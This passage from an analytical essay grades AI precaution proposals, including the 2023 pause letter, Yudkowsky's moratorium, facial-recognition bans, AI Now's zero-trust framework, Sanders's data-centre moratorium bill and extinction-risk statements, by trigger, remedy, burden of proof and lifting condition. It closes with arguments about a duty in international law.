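| Remedy | A voluntary halt to new training, with a government moratorium as the fallback | Fairly strong, but narrow |
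| Burden of proof | On developers, by implication | Strong on the proof reading, missing on the calendar reading |
| Standard of proof | "Beyond a reasonable doubt", for protocols | Strong, though "safe" is undefined |
| Lifting condition | At least six months | Weak on the calendar reading, very strong on the proof reading |

The grade for the remedy is the most debatable. The pause would have stopped research before anyone had built the product, which is earlier than drug approval applies. Tegmark had asked for an FDA for AI, and Albergotti asked him whether a company would already have created the danger by the time it had a model to test. Tegmark answered that governments tightly control dangerous virus research as well as the sale of medicines. But the pause would have left every existing model on sale, and the FAQ says it concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

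The letter strengthens its remedy by calling on governments to "step in" and impose a moratorium if the laboratories can't arrange a pause "quickly". But it gives no deadline for arranging the pause, and doesn't specify whether a government moratorium would also last six months.

### Too little, too much, or for the wrong people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because the letter was "asking for too little". He granted in TIME, a week after the letter's date, that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he expected the danger to begin when AI becomes smarter than people, and thought a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. He also thought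 there would be no second attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He later explained that he meant members should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, and that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike.

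This remedy is much stronger than the letter's, but Yudkowsky's main argument for it isn't precautionary. He calls extinction "the obvious thing that would happen", not a threat of unknown likelihood. Readers who agree can reach his conclusion by ordinary expected value, but others will need a different argument. When readers on the forum LessWrong discussed his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one put the risk at about 1 per cent and thought the proposals were deranged at such odds. Another replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. Both could be right, since research is far less drastic than a worldwide ban backed by force.

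Yudkowsky does make a precautionary argument about machine consciousness. He writes that if developers can't tell whether they are creating a self-aware being, they don't know what they are doing, and that this is a reason to stop.

Bengio answered people who thought a six-month pause futile by comparing it to climate policy, where efforts so far have been inadequate but every further step still helps. The comparison is fair as long as a small step doesn't prevent a larger one later. One LessWrong reader worried that it might, because campaigners would look bad if they came back with a better proposal after the first had failed.

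Other objectors suspected that the letter served companies that were behind in AI development. A freeze at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from pulling further ahead, and the signatories included Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of OpenAI's competitor Stability AI. The suspicion about Musk looks more plausible in hindsight, because his company xAI later trained Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

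But it's not clear that a pause would have hurt OpenAI. In April 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time (Slashdot, *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*). In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). Google was developing Gemini at the time and might have lost more. Altman's statements also expose a weakness in the calendar reading, because as far as GPT-5 was concerned, OpenAI could have observed a six-month pause by following its own schedule, without writing any safety protocols.

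Many of the prominent signatories were professors with no model to sell, so rivalry can't explain most of their support. Bengio thought that competition favoured the least careful companies, and that many people inside the industry were hoping for rules that would bind everyone. The institute argued similarly in its FAQ that the laboratories would like a pause but feared falling behind, and that a joint commitment would remove that pressure. Tegmark told Albergotti that lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China, whose government has its own reasons to stop a domestic company from building something it can't control. These arguments don't show that all the important players would have complied, and the letter requires a pause to be verifiable and to "include all key actors".

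Critics also objected that the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes this concern to virtually everyone who criticised the open letters of 2023. The institute answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

### No pause

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 on its web page in 2026, so most people who signed did so in the first six weeks. Someone leaked the letter before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names to the early list. The institute says it then improved its checks. Outside the profession, 59 per cent of 2,407 people surveyed in the United States supported the pause, according to *Measuring the Machine*.

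The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter had named as the fallback. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success. The letter may well have helped bring about the hearings, but this is hard to test because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians anyway.

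The letter only implies that developers must prove their systems safe, but the institute made this explicit after the six months had passed. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* reports that Tegmark wanted further development to stop until there were globally accepted safety standards. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called for licences to deploy powerful systems, conditional on developers "proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical". Writing for the institute on the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) said in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up. He criticised even the careful ones for experimenting until a model was manifestly dangerous and "only then considering a pause".

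Developers soon exceeded GPT-4's training compute. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, less than nine months after the letter, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. By June 2025 developers had trained over 30 models at GPT-4's scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

That count uses a round threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's figure, so it includes some models smaller than GPT-4. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists, 14 have estimates above GPT-4's. Some of these are too close to GPT-4's to be sure the models are larger, since estimates based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. The performance of those two depends partly on extra computation during use, so their scores are a weaker guide to the size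 of the training run. Altman's prediction was therefore half right, because developers found other ways to improve their models but also kept building bigger ones.

A fixed threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4" would by then have covered dozens of models instead of a handful of experiments. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it is necessary if the aim is to single out the few largest projects. Yudkowsky wanted to lower it, which is necessary if the aim is to keep everybody below a dangerous level of ability. The letter's threshold served both purposes in March 2023, when GPT-4 was the only model of its size.

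## Precaution as critics of present-day AI harms use it

Some of the strongest critics of the 2023 letter had been asking for bans and moratoria on AI for years. They worried about systems that police forces, employers and governments were already using, so they mostly proposed restricting particular uses, such as scanning faces in the street, whereas the Future of Life Institute had targeted models above a certain power.

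In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to bar city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, the first such ban in a large American city. The supervisors had some evidence to go on, but it was indirect. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Police want to match faces to names, which is a different task. Better evidence on matching came after the vote, in December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. The next month, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false match.

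San Francisco's ordinance sets a stricter rule for facial recognition than for other surveillance equipment. The supervisors found that facial recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and banned it. For other equipment, a department has to submit an impact report and persuade the supervisors that the benefits outweigh the costs, which amounts to a licensing scheme with the burden of proof on the department. Both rules bind only the city, so a shop may still scan its customers' faces.

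Two companies then adopted pauses. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, hoping that Congress would write rules in that time. Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police departments until there was a federal law. Congress passed no such law, and when the year ended Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. The pause letter later raised the same choice between ending a pause on a set date and ending it when a condition is met.

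In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for a broader ban than San Francisco's. Their joint opinion called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, whether by face, walk, voice or typing. The European Commission had proposed only to stop the police from identifying people in public in real time, with several exceptions, and the AI Act that the EU eventually adopted has this narrower kind of ban. The two bodies argued that people would lose their anonymity in public. More accurate software wouldn't meet this objection, because people have less anonymity the better a system recognises them.

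Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a broader demand that September. She asked states to halt the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and to ban any application that cannot comply with human rights law. She argued that assessing the risks takes time and that states should not let high-risk systems spread meanwhile. This is precaution in Gollier and Treich's sense, a way of deciding what to do while waiting for better information.

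Her office's report also sets a proper condition for lifting the moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces. Such conditions are rare in this literature. The moratorium should last at least until the authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy standards and that the technology has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. The authorities must therefore make the case, and they know roughly what they have to show. The report is not binding, and it does not specify how many errors would be "significant".

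### Before building a larger model

In 2021 Gebru turned from the uses of AI to the size of models, in a paper written with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big, and what developers should consider before building a larger one. A stochastic parrot is a language model that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

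"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended weighing the environmental harm and financial cost of language models first. Both often fall on people who get little in return. The paper asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

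Developers were also taking huge amounts of training text from the internet without knowing what was in it. OpenAI, for instance, assembled GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect no more data than they could document. It also recommended the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines before starting that its project has failed and works out why, and it encouraged research that doesn't depend on scale.

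Most of this is weak precaution. A developer who weighed everything conscientiously and then built the larger model anyway would have complied. The documentation rule is stricter because it would limit datasets to a size people can inspect, which might have ruled out most of the large models that followed. One sentence in the paper's conclusion also comes close to the Wingspread statement. It describes work on synthetic human behaviour as a "bright line", where people need to understand the downstream effects in order to block foreseeable harm. Someone building a chatbot that imitates a person would therefore have to work out the consequences first.

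The paper argues that language models only seem to understand, and that people who believe otherwise will trust them too much, which made it an awkward source for the Future of Life Institute to cite in its pause letter. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She added that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

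The four authors published a joint reply on 31 March 2023 through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and blamed the focus on them on longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most. They also thought such talk helps the companies, because people who believe a machine has a mind may hold it responsible for what it does, when the responsibility lies with its builders. They worried about worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

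The critics agreed with the letter's support for watermarks and other ways of telling real media from synthetic, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make such decisions, but they didn't want academics to make them either. They wanted to give a say to the people AI affects most, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce.

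The DAIR statement called for regulation but not a pause. It said companies should have to disclose their training data and model architectures, and people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. It placed "the onus of creating tools that are safe to use" on companies, which it explained as accountability for what their products put out. This is a burden of responsibility rather than a burden of proof. Under Wingspread, a pesticide maker has to make its case before selling, whereas a company that is accountable for its outputs can sell first and answer for the damage later.

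These critics' demands are therefore less strict than the letter's for anyone planning to train a larger model, but stricter for a company with a model already on sale, because the letter's demands would not have affected that model. The duties they propose also have no end date.

### Making companies prove it

In August 2023, three American advocacy groups went beyond asking companies to take responsibility and proposed making them prove, at every phase of an AI system's life, that it isn't harmful. The AI Now Institute wrote the proposal, *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), with Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It also calls on American policymakers to enforce existing laws vigorously and adopt "bright-line" rules that are easy to administer. Ben Winters of EPIC, who helped write it, told CyberScoop that the aim was to reverse the premise that companies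 can be trusted to regulate themselves.

The groups favor bright-line rules because they distrust alternatives such as audits, which they think look strong on paper but in practice strengthen large companies, overburden small ones and hinder regulators. They would prohibit some uses of AI, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring and firing. They would also bar the dominant cloud companies from owning large-scale commercial AI, because they think a company that rents out computing power should not compete with its own customers. An official enforcing such rules needs to establish only what a system does or who owns it, not how likely it is to cause harm.

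For everything else, the groups use drug approval as a guide. A drug company has to test a compound on animals and then in three phases of human trials before it can apply to sell it, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. The groups say they are "not necessarily" calling for a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, whose rules would have to be faster and more flexible. But they want strong requirements before deployment, with different tests for, say, a tool that detects disease and a program that screens job applicants.

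Taken literally, a requirement to prove that a system is not harmful cannot be met. Any program that screens job applicants, for example, will reject some good ones. The comparison with drugs suggests a more sensible reading, because the FDA approves medicines with harmful side effects if the benefits outweigh them. As with the pause letter, the detailed duties are more modest than the headline. Companies would have to document how they identify "reasonably foreseeable" harms and propose ways to mitigate them "where that is possible". The groups never set a standard of proof.

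AI Now then studied the FDA in more depth. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, a memo from an early meeting of experts, concluded that just making AI companies keep the records that drug companies keep would be a "step-change". By July 2024, when the institute was finishing *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it thought approval of AI before sale was a distant prospect, and it presented the FDA as a source of lessons rather than a road map.

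One of those lessons is that the approval process produces information. Remmelt (2024), in a forum post also called *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, picked out a passage in which AI Now credits the FDA with organising a field of expertise about medicines, while AI remains opaque. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* explained that the regulator sees the developer's evidence at the approval stage, before the product has spread, and becomes more expert by reading it. This is the remedy for the missing toxicity data that Sachs complained about. It also fits Randall's point that a measure needs less supporting evidence if it generates evidence.

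In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, AI Now also complains that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy, meaning whether a product works, when the two need judging together. Suppose a program rates job applicants by their facial expressions and wrongly rejects one suitable person in fifty. An employer might defend it if it picked better workers than human recruiters do. If it does no better than choosing at random, it has no benefit to outweigh the harm, and even a small risk is too much. Many of the products that worry AI Now could fail on efficacy alone, without anyone having to settle how dangerous they are.

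The drug model fits badly with the framework's aim of weakening large companies. Drug companies spend billions a year on research and trials, and a similar process for AI would favour large companies. Breaking up cloud and AI businesses would help somewhat, but a start-up would still have to pay for the tests.

### A moratorium on data centres

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate. The bill, which went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, draws on both sides of this quarrel. In the findings he quotes the pause letter at length, along with a later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes us out. Yet most of his conditions for ending the moratorium concern workers, civil rights and the neighbours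 of data centres.

Construction and upgrades would stop until Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs.
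- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They get no subsidies, they create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

One of the laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

| Question | Under S. 4214 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | Strong, since nobody has to show danger |
| Harm threshold | None, so a higher electricity bill counts as well as extinction | Strong |
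| Remedy | A halt to construction and upgrades, and a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Strong for new capacity, absent for existing models |
| Burden of proof | On no one during the moratorium, because evidence can't end it | Outside the usual scale |
| Standard of proof | AI products must later be "safe and effective" | Undefined |
| Lifting condition | New laws on all three subjects, and a clause ending the moratorium | Very strong |

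A developer can do nothing to meet this lifting condition, unlike the others discussed so far. A company with a perfect safety record and its own solar farm would wait as long as everyone else. The moratorium is mainly leverage. Deadlock in Congress now benefits developers because they can keep building, but under the moratorium it would stop them, giving the industry a reason to lobby for laws it might otherwise resist. Congress could formally end the halt at any time, because a later statute can repeal an earlier one.

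The evidence Sanders cites doesn't match the conditions for ending the moratorium very well. The findings are largely predictions by executives and scientists about lost jobs and lost control. The findings describe only one data centre, Mark Zuckerberg's project in Louisiana, which is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity a year as New Orleans. Sanders cites nothing on household bills or pollution, although the moratorium can't end until Congress has dealt with both.

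The remedy also addresses the catastrophes in the findings only indirectly. Existing data centres would keep running, and a laboratory could still use them to train a more dangerous model. The pause letter would have let the laboratory build the data centre but not train the model. In September Sanders targeted the models themselves with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

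The definition would cover some facilities that have little to do with AI. A data centre counts if it runs or develops AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. It also counts, whatever it computes, if it draws more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Maine's legislature had used the same 20-megawatt threshold in a moratorium that was to run until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

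### What the local votes were about

Towns and cities limited data centres, which Congress and the Maine legislature had not done. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other reports give different figures because they counted early. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45 measures, of which 33 had passed by the next morning. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 results that limited data centres and one that favoured them in 2026 up to 13 November.

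The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) exaggerates. No state banned data centers, though the article mentions at least six localities that voted for outright bans. National Law Review, which was advising developers, called many of the measures targeted. The most common kind capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some places adopted 180-day pauses or required public consent for large projects. The industry's one victory was small. According to Engadget, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

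The strictest measures are more precautionary than anything in the pause letter. A Kansas community imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, The New Republic reports. Monterey Park in California had already banned all data centres in June with 88 per cent of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. That ban will last unless voters lift it.

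But few of these voters were thinking mainly about dangerous AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent broadly distrusted AI or its industry, and one respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", one of the strongest forms of precaution. Counting the November results as votes for a pause in AI research would be a mistake.

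The votes may be better evidence for giving affected people a say, as Gebru and her co-authors wanted in 2023. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) connects them to Black environmental activists' long-standing demand to help decide whether a polluting facility gets built, as well as to be protected from its pollution. People with a say don't always refuse projects. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*.

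### Prevention, and where the doubt comes back

Much of what these critics propose is prevention, because it addresses documented harms. If a hiring program rejects women because they are women, using it violates the Civil Rights Act, and a court can rule so without a theory about uncertain threats. When AI Now and its partners ask for the enforcement of existing laws, they aren't invoking precaution.

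The cause of a present-day harm can still be uncertain. Suppose the average monthly electricity bill in a town rises from $100 to $130 in the two years after a data centre opens, while in a similar town without one it rises from $100 to $125. The best estimate of the data centre's effect is then $5 a month, not $30. If that estimate could easily be off by $10 either way, the true effect could be anywhere from a saving of $5 to an extra cost of $15.

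With evidence like that, neither side can prove its case, so the burden of proof can settle even an ordinary dispute about money that involves no speculation about superintelligence. The data centre gets built if the town has to show that it would raise bills, but not if the developer has to show that it wouldn't, as Sanders's third condition might require.

The scale of a harm can be just as uncertain. An error rate of one in a thousand means 50 false alarms if the police scan 50,000 people at a stadium, but 5,000 every day if they scan five million faces a day across a city. Testers can measure the error rate in advance, but not how widely the police will use the system or how often an officer will make an arrest without checking further.

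AI Now's demand for proof before release is precautionary even if every earlier product did damage, because the public hasn't yet used the product under review. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech argued for the framework on precautionary grounds, saying that governments must move swiftly "precisely because" opaque systems could have such enormous effects. Unlike people who worry about superintelligence, however, these critics can point to earlier cases, such as previous hiring programs when they worry about the next one.

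### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a regulator who waits for documented harm will always act too late to prevent a harm that can happen only once. In keeping with their priorities, AI Now and its partners would prohibit uses such as social scoring and sexual deepfakes, but none involving weapons or loss of control. By calling such dangers hypothetical, DAIR also seems to treat uncertainty as a reason to leave a serious threat alone, which the Rio Declaration forbids.

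The critics can reply that precaution applies only to risks supported by some evidence. The OECD excludes hypothetical effects and imaginary risks, and the critics thought powerful digital minds fell into this category. The dispute is therefore about whether the evidence for catastrophic risk is good enough, and people on both sides could accept the same principle. "Imaginary" was easier to defend as a description of "human-competitive intelligence" in early 2023 than it is now that AI systems can do so much more. Their greater ability doesn't settle whether such systems would escape human control.

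A more practical reply is that disclosure of training data, independent testing and approval before release would help against both biased models and lethal ones. AI Now and its partners even cite the industry's own warnings of extinction as a reason not to trust it. But the overlap is only partial, because a test designed to find discrimination in hiring won't reveal whether a model can help make a virus, and a check just before release comes too late for a system that does its damage inside the laboratory.

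The industry objects that bans sacrifice benefits to prevent exaggerated harms. In WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, blames misinformation for part of the opposition and hopes to persuade towns to lift their bans. Just after the election, another industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge" promising that its members would pay for their own power and use less water. The pledge is voluntary, so it won't reassure anyone who voted for a ban out of distrust. The Ohio village of Perry chose something in between, binding developers financially to their promises about jobs and tax revenue.

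Critics also doubt that caps of 20 to 25 megawatts have a clear technical basis and say they rest on outdated figures for average facility size, according to National Law Review. Its lawyers point out that existing data centres gain when new ones become harder to build, because they face less competition and can charge higher rents. A national moratorium would probably have the same effect on a larger scale. This is a problem for supporters who want to reduce the power of the big technology companies, because those companies already own many of the largest data centres.

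## Extinction-risk statements and the step from danger to duty

On 30 May 2023, ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement holds that the world should give priority to "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", as it should to other dangers that threaten whole societies, and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It does not ask anyone to stop work on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

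The sentence answers only one of the six questions to put to a rule, the one about harm, and it sets the threshold at extinction, the highest possible. Later bills defined catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars. The sentence doesn't specify what evidence should prompt action, what the action is, who bears the burden of proof, or when the work is done. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't help much, because governments handle the two so differently. They watch for new diseases and stockpile vaccines, but they limit nuclear weapons by treaty, and several keep large arsenals. One signatory could read the sentence as a call for research funding and another as a call for a ban.

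### Why so many people could sign it

The Center explained its purpose in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. It said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement was meant to make this easier. The statement was also meant to create "common knowledge", in which people who hold the same opinion know that others hold it too, and so worry less about looking like cranks. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views that people can respectably defend in public.

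A short text also loses fewer signatures. Suppose 1,000 experts agree that AI could cause extinction, and a draft adds three policy clauses, each of which 70 per cent of them would accept. If their opinions on the three clauses are independent, only 343 can sign the longer text (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice, people who accept one clause are more likely to accept the others, so the loss would be smaller, but it would have included the people whose names made the news. Sam Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance. He could sign the new sentence without delaying any of OpenAI's projects, and Bengio could sign it while still wanting a slowdown.

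The brevity annoyed some readers. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen*, an AI professor supported reducing any risk but thought the wording was bound to cause alarm and needed to be more specific. The complaint is fair, because nobody can check a danger without knowing how it is supposed to come about. A more specific statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

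Strictly speaking, the sentence isn't a precautionary rule, because it doesn't mention uncertainty. A person who puts the risk at 10 per cent can sign it on ordinary expected-value grounds. A person who thinks nobody knows the probability, and that this is no excuse for waiting, can sign it as well, and only the second person is relying on precaution. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, came closer to precaution in the press release. He observed that pandemics weren't on the public's radar before COVID-19, and said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". He didn't specify the guardrails. (The later call to prohibit superintelligence does name a remedy, and a drastic one.)

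### What governments and scientists added

In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, repeated the Center's sentence to the UN General Assembly, according to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Six weeks later his government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not contain the word "extinction".

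*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by 25 researchers including Bengio and Hinton, went much further. It set out a plan that answers nearly all six questions. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

| Question | Center for AI Safety | Bletchley Declaration | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | None | AI reaching set capability milestones |
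| Harm threshold | Extinction | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of control |
| Remedy | "Mitigating" | Research, safety testing and cooperation | Audits and safety cases, and for exceptionally capable systems a licence or a halt |
| Burden of proof | On nobody | On nobody, though developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | On developers |
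| Standard of proof | None | None | Risks within "acceptable limits" |
| Lifting condition | None | None | A halt lasts until "adequate protections are ready" |

The Bletchley Declaration concedes that the abilities of frontier models "are not fully understood" and concludes that understanding them is urgent. It treats this ignorance as a reason for more study while development continues, whereas the Wingspread statement would have counted it against the developer. The countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A government could cite scientific uncertainty as its reason for postponing a law without contradicting the Bletchley text, which in that respect is weaker than even the Rio Declaration. As with the Center's sentence, the mild wording probably explains why it has so many signatories.

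Bengio and colleagues write that developers of frontier AI "should carry the burden of proof" and demonstrate "that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits". Because the duty concerns plans, it can apply before a model is finished. Governments would set the limits. The University of Oxford's press release on the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, made the demand sound far stricter by stating that companies have to demonstrate that their systems "cannot cause harm".

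The paper gives several reasons for putting the burden on developers. Current tests can easily miss problems, so nobody should treat a powerful system as "safe unless proven unsafe". Governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly, whereas developers already know their own systems. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which quotes the Center's sentence and then proposes a similar duty, extends this point to high-risk industries with mature risk management in general. American chemicals law, as Sachs described it, is an exception to the pattern.

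If tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can't rely on them to prove safety either. A model that did something dangerous 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 test runs without doing it about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean runs, a developer can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs, and the result would hold only for situations like the tested ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. They also think the burden is politically workable, because it is easier to make the safety case for a system that can't do very much. The same rule gets stricter as models improve, without anyone amending it, and at some level of ability it may amount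 to a ban.

They justify acting early by saying that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts chaired by Bengio published in 2025 and again in 2026, is more even-handed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to do anything. The 2025 edition mentions two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. One brings specific safeguards into force when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before release.

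A lack of evidence favours the developer if safeguards require evidence of danger, and the public if the developer must supply evidence of safety. Neither rule resolves the dilemma, but a duty to test or to let auditors in is the easiest to defend on limited evidence, for Randall's reason that it produces knowledge.

### A duty in international law

All of these texts are recommendations or political promises. Three law professors in Hong Kong, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, and that it follows from the precautionary principle. Their argument has four steps:

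1. The danger is of the right kind. The alarm of so many leading experts is enough to meet Rio's threshold of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. The principle reaches beyond the environment. States have written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and EU courts apply it to health and consumer safety.
3. It obliges states to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to the duty of due diligence, which applies as soon as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards them is in breach.
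4. The right to life extends this duty to private companies. Human rights treaties don't bind companies, but they do require states to protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee asks for due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a case from 2022 it considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to license and supervise dangerous activities.

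The professors chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals that can hear complaints, whereas a court with jurisdiction over precaution in general might be hard to find. They leave open what form the regulation should take.

The second and fourth steps are the weakest, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the evidence against them. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body observed that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life, but it was addressing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The European court has treated a waste-collection site and a reservoir close to people's homes as dangerous activities, but the way a reservoir can kill people is well understood. A court could accept all of these rulings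 and still hold that losing control of a machine is not yet "reasonably foreseeable". In cases about protecting particular people from violence, the same European court has asked for a "real and immediate risk", which would be harder still to show.

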